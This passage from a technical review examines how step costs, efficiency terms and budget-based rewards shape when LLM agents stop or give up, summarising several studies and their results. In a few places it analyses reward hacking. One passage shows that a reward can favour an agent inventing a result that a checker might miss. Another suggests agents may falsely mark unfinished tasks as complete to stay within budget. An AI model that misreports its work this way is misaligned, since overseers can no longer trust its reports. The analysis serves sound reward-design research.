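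### Efficiency terms that skip failed runs

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained agents to cope with tools that fail. In some tasks retrying works, in others the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest the environment blocks every path, so the agent should hand the task to a person. The reward for a run of *T* turns is:

- for a completed task, max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *T* − 12)) × *r*
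- for any other run, 0.3 × the share of the required actions that the agent performed × *r*.

The factor *r* is 1 unless the agent repeats itself. It drops to 0.5 after three identical calls and to 0 after four.

The number of turns affects the reward only when the agent completes the task. An agent that has performed half the required actions when it meets a dead end earns 0.15 whether it stops at turn 10 or continues to the limit of 25. Another turn can increase this partial credit and can't reduce it unless the agent repeats itself, so the agent has a slight incentive to continue.

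A correct handover earns nothing either, because the team feared that rewarding it would encourage the agent to stop too early. Instead, the training prompt instructs the agent to hand over only after retrying and switching. Once training included blocked tasks, the share of runs that ended in a handover rose from 23.7% to 33.3%, but the team does not treat this as evidence that the agent stopped at the right times.

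The tests on new tasks included only solvable tasks. When tools failed at random, the training and the extra prompt raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20.1% to 40.8%. In one such test, the average run grew from 10.3 to 13.4 steps and from 70,000 to 117,000 tokens. Retrying a failed tool or switching to another takes extra steps, so some of this growth was probably useful, but the averages combine successful and failed runs and don't show how long the failed runs lasted.

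Agents often waste the most on tasks they fail. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many tokens models used per correct response. For most models, trying to answer unanswerable questions used the most tokens by this measure, because they searched again and again. A reward multiplier on successful runs does not discourage this.

An efficiency term also affects the reward for failed runs if the designer adds it to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to divide problems among larger models and tools. A correct answer earns 1, and correct formatting, varied use of tools and efficiency earn up to 1 each. The efficiency term is the average of a score for tokens and a score for tool costs. Each score is 1 up to a target (12,288 tokens or 8 cost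 units) and falls steadily to 0 at twice the target.

A wrong answer within both targets therefore earns a full point for efficiency, the same amount a correct answer earns for correctness. A run that is making no progress scores higher if it ends before it passes the targets. But ending after 2,000 tokens earns no more than ending after 12,000, so the reward limits waste without encouraging the agent to stop as early as possible.

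### When the nearest exit is a loss

Penalizing failed runs for time creates a different danger, which a standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, illustrates with a grid four squares wide and three high. A robot moves one square at a time until it reaches one of two exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move carries a penalty and sometimes slips sideways. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of university lecture notes, describes the best policy at different penalties. When the penalty is very small, the robot takes long detours to avoid the −1 exit. As the penalty rises, it takes shorter, riskier routes. Above about 1.6, it goes straight to the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 exit.

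In the simple case where moves never slip, an agent in the bottom right corner can reach the losing exit in one move or the winning exit in four. Losing earns −1 − *c* and winning earns 1 − 4*c*, so losing is better once *c* exceeds two thirds.

An AI agent can avoid further charges by ending the run. If each turn carries a charge of *c*, completing a task in *n* turns earns 1 − *nc*. With a charge of 0.02 and no reward for stopping, any task that needs more than 50 turns is worth less than quitting immediately, even if success is certain. The software repairs in Zhang's survey took about 64 turns on average, so this agent would do best to abandon a repair of that length at the start.

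A step penalty also doesn't determine how the agent ends the run. If an honest report of failure earns 0, and so does a made-up result that the checker catches, the agent does better by making up a result, since the checker may miss it. When a passing result earns 1, honest reporting is the better choice only if its reward exceeds the chance that a false result passes.

Yuan and colleagues saw something similar when they skipped the supervised stage that teaches their model to call tools. The model soon stopped using tools and answered every problem in a single turn. They attribute this to malformed tool calls, which left the model with few rewards to learn from. The efficiency term probably also encouraged this behavior, because an immediate answer earns all of it.

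### Why a step cost changes the best policy

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a goal without changing what it should ultimately do, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which additions are safe. The designer gives each state *x* a number Φ(*x*), its potential, and adds

γΦ(*y*) − Φ(*x*)

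to the reward for each move from state *x* to state *y*. An addition of this form never changes the best policy. For any other form, there is some environment in which it does.

The proof works because the additions cancel along the run. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they contribute the same constant to every policy's total from a given starting point, so an agent can't earn more by going in circles. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that in tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be 0.

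A step cost can't meet that condition, because a penalty is safe only if the agent gets all of it back, and a step cost is never returned. To deduct 0.02 per turn without discounting, the potential would have to fall by 0.02 each turn and then return to 0 at the end. Over ten turns, the agent would lose 0.02 on each of the first nine and gain 0.18 on the last.

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that lacked the safe form. The designers had not meant to change the best policy, whereas a step cost is meant to change it. When only success is rewarded, the best policy is never to stop, and safe shaping would preserve that policy. A bonus for passing intermediate tests, for example, might help an agent learn faster, but in the safe form it could not make giving up worthwhile. The step cost should change the policy only as much as the real cost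 of a turn justifies, because a larger charge makes the agent abandon work worth finishing.

### Experiments that varied the price

Yuan and colleagues trained their model with four targets for tool costs and measured accuracy on competition mathematics.

| Tool-cost target | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.20% | 47,200 |
| 8 | 82.34% | 55,063 |
| 12 | 83.05% | 58,900 |
| 16 | 83.18% | 62,300 |

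Halving the target from 8 to 4 saved 14% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.14 points. The team attributes the drop to the model calling fewer tools and so checking its answers less. Raising the target from 4 to 8 used about 250,000 more tokens for each additional correct answer, and raising it from 8 to 12 used about 540,000. Raising it from 12 to 16 used 2.6 million, but the 0.13-point gain in accuracy could be chance. The experiment can't show how the charge affects giving up, because the team had removed training questions that another model failed on all eight attempts.

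Oh and Lee trained their stopping network on many values of γ and gave it the current value as an input, so they could change the charge for each step without retraining. The WebShop result given earlier came from γ = 0.99, with which the agent used 3,464 reasoning tokens per task. With γ = 0.98, it used 2,675 and completed 40.3% of tasks, 2.5 percentage points fewer. Such a network could suit a company whose compute prices change often.

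Reducing the reward for each step doesn't guarantee that an agent will adjust its behavior. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave Qwen3-8B data files whose format it had to work out. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked. Each test multiplied the final reward by one discount and each code run by another, and the discounts varied from task to task. When a code run reduced the reward much less than a test did, a good agent would often run its code immediately.

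Through reinforcement learning with these discounts, the model learned to test first on every task, whatever their size, which raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. Ding and colleagues then trained a small separate network to estimate a file's likely formats from its name. With these estimates in its prompt, the model adapted to the discounts, and its average reward after training was 0.268.

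A simpler game showed the effect more clearly. One of three boxes held a prize, and the model could either pick a box or check one first, which discounted the prize by a factor of γ. The best policy is to pick a box once the chance that it holds the prize exceeds γ. Without training, the model followed this policy in 23% of games when it had to estimate the chances itself and in 94% when the prompt stated them. Ding and colleagues tested only when to stop gathering information, since every file could be read and every game had a prize. But deciding to give up depends on the same kind of estimate, and penalizing each step may not be enough to teach an agent to make it.

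*Pay-per-search models are Abstention Models* describes another experiment, in which a model was rewarded for correct answers and penalised for searches. The model learned to search mainly when it didn't know the answer, so a request to search could serve as an "I don't know". Nobody had to label in advance which questions the model could answer. These were single questions, however, and an agent on a long task needs to use its tools even when things are going well.

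### Charging failures only against other failures

*Beyond Success and Failure* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for penalising long failures without making a quick failure look better than a success. The method trains agents that operate computer screens, treating all successful runs of a task as good examples and all failed runs as bad ones. It gives shorter successes more weight and discourages a failed run more strongly the longer it continued after going wrong.

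To find where a run went wrong, the method compares its screenshots with those of the shortest successful run of the same task and looks for the first clear difference. The error count is the number of steps taken after the two runs diverge, plus one. A run that followed the successful one for 10 steps and ended at step 12 gets an error count of 3. If it had continued to step 50, the count would be 41. An agent that has gone wrong therefore gets a smaller penalty if it stops soon. But a run that quits on its first step has a count of 1 or 2, so among failed runs, those where the agent barely tried also get a small penalty.

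The team tested the method on 222 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. On tasks where all the compared models had the same outcome, failed runs averaged 26.72 steps with the length adjustments and 29.87 with the same training without them. Successful runs averaged 8.19 and 9.13 steps. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 50.0% of the tasks with the adjustments and 47.3% without them. That gain is only about six tasks, the same tasks were used for training, and the team reported the best version of each model.

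The failures still lasted more than 26 steps on average. One reason may be that the method needs a successful run for comparison, and it discards any task on which all eight attempts had the same outcome. Infeasible tasks therefore never enter training, and the agents learned about ending failed runs only from tasks that another attempt had completed.

### Setting the price

A natural value for the step cost is the cost of a turn divided by the value of a finished task. If a turn uses 2 cents of computing and a finished repair is worth $20, *c* is 0.001. At this step cost and with no stop reward, the repair agent in the earlier example stops after 26 failed turns and abandons 0.3% of feasible tasks. The 0.02 used earlier would mean that a turn costs 40 cents.

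A charge for tokens and tool fees follows the real cost better than a flat charge per turn. An agent usually rereads its whole record at every turn, so later turns use more tokens, and some tools are far more expensive than others. Yuan and colleagues' scheme, for example, charges four units for a call to a tool that samples four solutions, one for a call to a single model, and nothing for running a piece of code.

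GRPO can distort even a well-chosen step charge, because its scaling removes the size of the charge, just as it removes the size of a stop reward. If 16 runs at one task all fail, eight after 10 turns and eight after 50, each short run gets an advantage of +0.97 and each long run gets −0.97, whether the charge *c* is 0.02 or 0.0001. Now suppose *c* is 0.0001 and each long run had a 1% chance of success. Continuing is then right, because the extra 40 turns add 0.01 to the average reward and subtract only 0.004. But most such groups contain no success, and their combined push towards stopping far outweighs the push towards continuing from the groups with a success.

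An algorithm without that scaling, such as Tai and colleagues', keeps the two effects in proportion. Another option is to ignore groups whose rewards barely differ, as Chen and colleagues did in training for Bench2Robust, with a cutoff of 0.01 standard deviation. That would remove the distortion in this example, but the agent would learn nothing from tasks on which every run failed.

A team that doesn't know how much a finished task is worth can choose a target length and let the step penalty adjust to meet it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes LEASH, a method that raises the penalty when a model's answers run longer than the target and lowers it when they are shorter. A penalty set this way depends on the mix of training tasks. If half the tasks are infeasible and the agent persists with them, the average length rises and so does the penalty, including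 on long feasible tasks that the agent should finish.

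## What do rewards tied to a budget teach about stopping?

People often limit what an agent may use on a task, for example to 20 turns or a dollar in search fees. A trainer can tie the reward to that limit, so that 18 turns count as efficient under one budget and wasteful under another. Most such rewards teach an agent to finish within its budget, but few teach it to stop sooner when it cannot complete the task, because most don't penalize turns within the budget.

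### One agent, many budgets

The broadest comparison is in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) at Apple and the University of Oxford. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The prompt states the agent's total budget, and after every turn the environment reports how much is left. Each budget limits one resource, which can be turns, calls to apps or the tokens the agent generates. The team trained a separate agent for each resource, but each agent had to handle budgets of many sizes.

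To choose the budget sizes, they trained an agent on success alone and recorded how much it used. They then took six values between the 1st and 90th percentiles of that usage, which for the larger model were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 turns.

The reward depends on *R*, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and *x*, the share of the budget that the run used. The team compared ten formulas for the reward.

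| Objective | Reward |
|---|---|
| Trunc | *R*, with the run cut off at the budget |
| Gate | *R* within the budget, 0 beyond it |
| Gate-Neg | *R* within the budget, −1 beyond it |
| Linear-Mag | *R* within the budget, *R* − ½ × min(1, *x* − 1) beyond it |
| Exp-Mag | *R* within the budget, *R* × e^(−2(*x* − 1)) beyond it |
| Sigmoid-Gate | *R* within the budget, *R* + 1 − 2σ(2(*x* − 1)) beyond it |
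| Rate | *R* within the budget, *R* − Λ beyond it |
| Dual | *R* within the budget, *R* − Λ − ½ × min(1, *x* − 1) beyond it |
| Linear-Cost | *R* − min(1, *x*/2) |
| Sigmoid | *R* − σ(2(*x* − 1)) |

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at *z* = 0.

Λ is a penalty for exceeding the budget, and training adjusts it separately for each budget size. It starts at 0, rises when agents exceed that budget in more than 5% of runs, and falls when they exceed it less often. For the larger model, if agents exceed a budget half the time, its penalty rises by 0.06 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.027 per update. The penalty is capped at 1 for Rate and ½ for Dual, so a success over budget never earns less reward than a failure within it.

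Lamb and colleagues credit Linear-Cost to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a language model whose users request an effort level instead of setting a limit. The model's training penalizes tokens more heavily at lower effort levels.

### Which objectives worked best

The main test was AppWorld, in which an agent carries out everyday requests by writing programs that operate simulated apps. The team measured success within budget, the share of runs that complete the task without exceeding the limit. They also measured compliance, the share of runs that end within the limit when nobody cuts them off.

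Telling the untrained models their budget helped little. Even with 36 turns, the larger one completed only 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training on success alone helped, but the agent then used roughly the same amount whatever its budget. The better budget-based rewards improved both measures. Agents with a turn budget also learned to do more in each turn, making about 1.9 app calls per turn with 10 turns and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32, while the agent trained on success alone made about one.

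These gains held at AppWorld budgets that the agents had not seen in training, including turn and app-call budgets below and above the training range. Without further training, the gains also held on 417 harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios. New agents trained in BabyAI, a text-based grid world where the agent moves objects and opens doors, showed similar trends.

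The next table ranks the objectives across eight combinations of model, environment and resource. The average gap is the difference, in percentage points, between an objective's success within budget and the best result any objective achieved at the same budget.

| Objective | Average gap to the best | Share of budgets where it was best | Share within two points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
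| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 7.8% | 22.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

Dual had the smallest average gap, and Sigmoid-Gate most often performed best at individual budgets. Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance but completed fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the fixed penalty made agents hesitant near the limit.

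Most of these results come from a single training run. When the team repeated the training with other random seeds, Linear-Mag's success rate varied by around ten points at medium budgets, and Sigmoid-Gate's varied by a few points. One-point differences among the top four objectives therefore mean very little.

Trunc's weakness is that it cuts every run off at the limit, so the training data contains no overspent turns. Gate lets an overspending run continue but gives it a reward of 0. If another run in the group succeeds within budget, training then discourages the overspending run's actions.

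### The same rewards on an infeasible task

Suppose an agent has a budget of 20 turns and a task that cannot be done. It may stop honestly at turn 4, stop honestly at turn 18, or keep working until it fails at turn 30. The table gives the reward for each run. For comparison, the last column shows a success at turn 18 on a feasible task.

| Objective | Stop at turn 4 | Stop at turn 18 | Failure at turn 30 | Success at turn 18 |
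|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 0 | 0 | 0 (cut off at turn 20) | 1 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate-Neg | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Linear-Mag | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Exp-Mag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0 | 0 | −0.46 | 1 |
| Rate | 0 | 0 | 0 to −1, depending on Λ | 1 |
| Dual | 0 | 0 | −0.25 to −0.75, depending on Λ | 1 |
| Linear-Cost | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.75 | 0.55 |
| Sigmoid | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.73 | 0.55 |

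Gate gives all three failures the same reward, as the success-only reward does. Gate-Neg separates the run that exceeded the budget from the other two but gives the same reward for stopping at turn 4 as at turn 18. Five of the ten objectives share this pattern of penalizing failed runs only for exceeding the budget, which gives the agent a reason to end the run by turn 20 but no reason to end it sooner. Only Linear-Cost and Sigmoid, which penalize turns within the budget, give a higher reward for stopping at turn 4 than at turn 18.

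These differences affect what the agent learns. Lamb and colleagues trained it with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. If four of the eight runs in a group at the infeasible task stop at turn 4 and the other four at turn 18, the average reward under Linear-Cost is −0.275, so the early stops get an advantage of +0.175 and the late ones −0.175. Under Gate, every advantage is 0, and the training discards such groups.

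Under Gate-Neg, infeasible tasks affect the agent only while some of its runs still overspend. Once every run ends by turn 20, the rewards are equal again and the agent stops learning from these tasks. Rate has the opposite gap as well. If all eight runs overspend, each loses the same Λ, so the rewards don't favour any run. Dual was designed to fill that gap with a second penalty that grows with the overspending, up to twice the budget. If a group's runs end at turns 25 and 35, the shorter ones therefore still get higher rewards.

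### A limit that works as a price

Linear-Cost applies a step cost of 1/(2*B*) to each turn, where *B* is the stated budget in turns, until the run has used twice its budget. With a budget of 20 turns, the step cost is 0.025, and the repair agent from the earlier example would stop after 11 failed turns. It would stop after 7 with a budget of 10 turns and after 19 with a budget of 100. Under Gate, the same agent would use its whole budget in all three cases.

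With a budget of 20, Sigmoid's penalty per turn rises from about 0.011 on the first turn to about 0.025 on the twentieth, then falls. The incentive to stop is therefore weaker in the first few turns, when stopping would save the most.

Penalizing turns within the budget also causes false aborts. Under Linear-Cost, using the whole budget lowers the reward by 0.5. Suppose a task needs all 20 turns and has a 40% chance of success, and the agent cannot tell before the end whether it will succeed. Carrying on earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, while quitting after one turn earns −0.025, so quitting is the better choice under this reward. But a person who offers 20 turns may be willing to spend them on a 40% chance. The penalty treats a full budget as worth half a finished task. A team that values the task at ten times the budget could divide *x* by 10 instead of 2.

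In the experiments, this pressure did little visible harm. Linear-Cost came within half a point of Gate on the average gap. Lamb and colleagues conclude that applying a penalty before the limit does not necessarily improve success within budget. There is little reason to expect it to on feasible tasks. The benefit should be turns saved on infeasible tasks, which their two measures, success and compliance, do not count. An agent that fails at turn 4 gets the same scores as one that fails at turn 18.

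### What the agents could not report

Lamb and colleagues describe no infeasible tasks. The nearest thing in their training was a feasible task with too small a budget. The smallest budget was 10 turns, and almost all runs of the agent trained on success alone had used more than that. Agents completed some of these tasks by making more calls in each turn. The results do not show whether agents gave up on the others before reaching the limit, or when.

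The agents also had no way to report that a task could not be done. In AppWorld and ASTRA, an agent ends a run by calling a function that marks the task as complete. Under Gate-Neg, an agent that is nearly out of turns does best to call this function whether or not the work is done. Some of the high compliance may therefore come from agents marking unfinished tasks as complete. BabyAI has no such function, so an agent there cannot end a run early.

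A better design would also reward the agent for stopping with an honest report. If the report earns 0.3 on top of Linear-Cost, stopping at turn 4 earns 0.20, stopping at turn 18 earns −0.15, and falsely declaring success at turn 4 still earns −0.10. *AppWorld-UL*, a set of 306 tasks built on AppWorld, could be used to test this. The agent has to deal with its user as well as the apps, and may have to tell the user that an instruction is infeasible.

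### Rewards for unspent budget

A trainer can also pay a bonus for what the agent leaves unspent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, did this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with budgets of one to five searches in training. The bonus multiplies two factors, both of which are 0 if the answer is wrong:

- the share of the budget left unspent
- a score between 0 and 1 that compares the run with the other correct runs in its group, and is highest for the run with the fewest searches.

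Suppose an agent with five searches answers correctly after two, leaving 0.6 of its budget. If the correct runs in its group used between one and four searches, its second score is about 0.67, and the product of the two numbers is 0.4. Training then multiplies the bonus by a weight proportional to the share of correct runs in the group, so the bonus matters most on easy questions.

No run can be correct on a question that has no answer, so an agent that gives up after one search gets no bonus, and neither does an agent that uses all five. Sun and colleagues intended this, because they didn't want agents to miss correct answers on hard questions by trying to save searches.

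They also checked whether the bonus caused premature stops, which few of the studies on budgets do. On one set of questions, they compared the agent trained with the bonus to a version trained without it. The agent got 417 questions right that the other version got wrong, and 77 wrong that the other version got right. It had left searches unused in only 41 of those 77, or 0.33% of the test set. Premature stops were therefore rare, at least on questions that have answers.

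The bonus also reduced searching. The figures for accuracy and for correct answers per search imply about 1.1 searches per question with the bonus and 1.5 without it. Agents kept improving at budgets of six to eight searches, beyond the training range. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight. But these runs are too short to show much about when an agent should abandon a long one.

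### Penalising the early exit

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, went further and penalised a wrong answer for leaving budget unused. Their concern was that a penalty for overspending alone encourages a model to quit on questions it has not yet solved. They trained a small controller that steers a larger model's reasoning within a token budget. If *b* is the share of the budget left at the end, negative when the model has overspent, the reward is:

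- 1 for a correct answer within the budget, and 1 − α|*b*| for a correct answer beyond it
- −α|*b*| for a wrong answer, whether the model stopped short of the budget or went past it.

α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty, and there is no penalty within 10% of the budget. In the 20-turn example with α = 1, a failure at turn 4 earns −0.8, one at turn 19 earns 0 and one at turn 30 earns −0.5. An honest early stop on an infeasible task would thus earn less than a failure that runs 50% over budget. The early-exit penalty for phone agents in MobileGUI-RL has the same flaw, except that it never penalizes a failed run for going on too long.

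Xia and colleagues' reward worked as intended on mathematics questions that all have answers. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 51.3% to 60.0% with 37% fewer tokens. On the easier MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 85.2% with 57% fewer tokens. A trainer who adds infeasible tasks would have to exempt honest stops from the penalty.

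### Enforcing a budget without training

A reward tied to a budget can also serve as a goal for planning instead of training. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay for each tool call. The reward is the quality of the final answer, from 0 to 1, if total spending stays within the budget, and 0 otherwise. This is Gate with partial credit, so it also gives no reason to stop a hopeless task early. Liu, Tian and colleagues did not train on it, because tools and prices change too often for a trained agent to keep up.

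INTENT simulates the rest of the agent's plan before each call and blocks the call if the plan looks too expensive. To allow for retries, it divides each tool's price by the estimated chance that a call will give the agent what it needs. A call that costs 10 and has an estimated one-in-ten chance of working counts as 100, which is more than the budget of 50 in the main tests. The method would tend to block calls to a tool that almost never works, and such a tool is one reason a task can become infeasible. After a block, the agent receives the simulated plan, with the estimated chances that its calls will succeed, and has to find another plan, but the method includes no instruction to report that none exists.

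The tests used 765 tasks with invented prices. When the prompt included the prices and the spending so far, GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded the budget on 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%. INTENT never exceeded it, and it raised the share of tasks completed from 30.9% to 63.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 48.5% to 76.0% for GPT-5 nano. The paper also reports completions as a share of the tasks that could be solved within the budget, and comparing the two figures implies that about 18% of the tasks (roughly 140) could not be. These are the kind of infeasible tasks this report is about, but the main results do not report spending on them separately.

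### What a budget message does by itself

Telling an agent its budget can also make it work longer. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't told about the budget, it used about 14 searches on average, barely more than it used with a limit of 30. It often stopped because it thought it had the answer or was stuck, with most of its budget unused.

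Showing models their used and remaining budget after each tool response raised accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three benchmarks. Adding a planner that adjusts its effort to the remaining budget and a checker that examines each proposed answer produced much larger gains. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 14.6% with the budget messages alone and to 24.6% with the full system, BATS. Lamb and colleagues' much smaller untrained models did poorly even with such messages.

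The checker in BATS can abandon a line of search that looks unpromising, which is a limited form of stopping. But the standard system then uses the remaining budget for new attempts until it runs out of searches or page visits, so it would use up its budget on a question that has no answer. A variant that stops at the first answer the checker accepts would do the same, unless the checker accepted a wrong answer.

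## How can one tell at which turn the infeasibility became evident?

Suppose an agent has to take a payment but has no payment tool. It reads the customer's order, checks the stock and looks up the address. At turn 4 it requests a list of its tools, and none of them can take a payment. It tries a few workarounds anyway and reports at turn 9 that it cannot complete the task.

The task was infeasible from the start because the tool it required never existed. This became evident at turn 4, when the agent's record first contained enough information to establish it. The agent reported the problem at turn 9. Since it could not have known before turn 4, it wasted five turns rather than nine.

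A task can become impossible at one turn, the evidence can appear at a later one, and the agent can stop later still. For example, an agent might overwrite the only copy of a file at turn 12, find the file empty at turn 15 and give up at turn 30. An agent can also give up before the evidence appears. In the payment example, an agent that stopped at turn 2 would be right by luck. It would also have stopped on the same task with a payment tool, because the two runs look identical until turn 4.

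Agents often have evidence of trouble long before they act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. Most of these tasks were feasible, so the evidence usually showed that an agent was mistaken, not that the task was infeasible. No human checked a sample of the annotations.

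### Planting the obstacle

A researcher who puts an obstacle in a task knows what the evidence for it will look like. Cheng and colleagues made tasks infeasible by removing tools, and because the prompt listed every available tool, the evidence was there before the agent acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents should decline, separates obstacles present at the outset from those that appear during the work, as Chen and colleagues did in *Agentic Self-Awareness*.

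Planting an obstacle determines what the evidence is, but not when a particular agent will find it. One agent may list its tools at turn 2 and another at turn 20. To identify the turn, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, introduced 12 conditions, nearly all of them faults, into 102 software repair tasks and wrote a "blocker card" for each condition. The card lists the error messages to expect, the checks that would confirm the obstacle and the reasonable attempts to get round it. A program then compares every tool call and result with the card and marks the turn at which the evidence is complete.

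The cards distinguish the first sign of trouble from sufficient evidence. If a software package is missing, an import error is only the first sign, and the evidence is sufficient once an attempt to install or download the package has also failed. In one run, the source folder was read-only. By turn 5 the agent had seen its edit refused, found that the administrator owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions, which was enough to know that it needed outside help.

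On average, infeasibility became evident at about turn 7.5 of a possible 80. Among runs that needed outside help, 98.6% collected sufficient evidence, but 33.5% still used up the whole budget. Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions for using it, cut the share that ran to the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. Much of the delay in reporting infeasibility therefore came from the options agents had for ending a run rather than a lack of evidence.

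This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it works only for planted obstacles. A card can also omit evidence that its writer did not foresee.

### Asking a judge to read the run

A language model can look for evidence that takes many forms. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, used one to study agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their 889 questions each chain together two to five steps of reasoning, one of which cannot be completed. The flaw is a false premise in 486 questions, a fact that nobody knows in 317, and a missing detail in 86, such as a "we" that could mean anyone. Its position in the chain also varies:

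- **First (216 questions).** One question asks how to value the asset at the centre of the next economic bubble to burst. Nobody knows which asset that will be.
- **Middle (231).** Another asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of a competition that Eritrea first entered in Sydney. The agent can work out that this is the Olympics, but not who the host will be.
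- **Last (442).** A third asks only which country will host the 2050 edition of the competition, this time identified through Cuba.

The team built these questions from existing unanswerable ones, adding steps before or after the flaw by following links between Wikipedia articles. In a manual check, 80 of 89 questions were sound.

Ten models attempted every question with up to eight searches and no hint that some had no answer. A judge model, GLM-5.1, classified each reply. A reply counted as a correct halt if it declined, asked for clarification or qualified the answer, and did so for the right reason.

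The judge also looked for the first turn with sufficient evidence of the flaw. A search result counted only if it directly contradicted the false premise, exposed the missing detail or established that the fact was unknown. The agent's own correct diagnosis also counted. Poor search results and general doubt did not, however often they recurred. If the evidence came from a search result, the agent had one more turn to take it in before its effort counted as wasted.

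Xie and colleagues then measured how many runs made further tool calls after that point, and how many tokens they used. The last three columns of the table leave out runs that used all eight searches without replying, and the last two also leave out runs in which the judge found no turn where the infeasibility became evident.

| Model | Correct halt | Answered anyway | Ran out of searches | Evident turn found | Kept searching after it | Tokens used after it |
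|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% | 60.4% | 14.5% | 2,457 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 29.5% | 59.8% | 6.5% | 41.8% | 17.0% | 3,411 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% | 48.4% | 18.2% | 2,808 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 11.6% | 704 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% | 59.0% | 51.3% | 7,865 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 55.1% | 57.9% | 10,321 |
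| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% | 52.4% | 37.6% | 3,936 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 22.5% | 2,561 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 32.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 27.3% | 3,024 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% | 52.8% | 30.9% | 3,144 |

The best model halted correctly on only 42.9% of the questions. All ten models did best when the flaw came last. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, halted correctly on 55.4% of those questions, compared with 29.6% when the flaw came first and 31.2% when it was in the middle. When models declined, they gave the right reason 84.7% to 98.4% of the time, so they had more trouble deciding to decline than explaining why.

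GPT-5.4 wasted the fewest tokens after the evident turn, but mostly because it gave wrong answers quickly. A short delay is a good sign only if the run ends in a correct stop. In one of its worst runs, the question described Isaac Newton without naming him and asked for the release date of his first number-one pop hit. The first search gave GPT-5.4 enough information to see the question's mistake, but it used another 15,248 tokens and answered with a song by Olivia Newton-John.

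The figures also understate the waste for some models. For three of the ten, more than half the runs used all eight searches without producing a reply. In those runs, which are the most like an agent that never stops, the judge did not look for the turn at which the infeasibility became evident.

A human reviewer checked the judge on 43 search runs without seeing its labels. They agreed in 41 runs on whether infeasibility became evident at any turn. In the 26 runs where both found such a turn, they chose the same one in 25 and were three turns apart in the other. The audit supports the judge's labels both on whether there was such a turn and on which turn it was. However, it relied on one reviewer and on short runs, where there are few turns to choose from.

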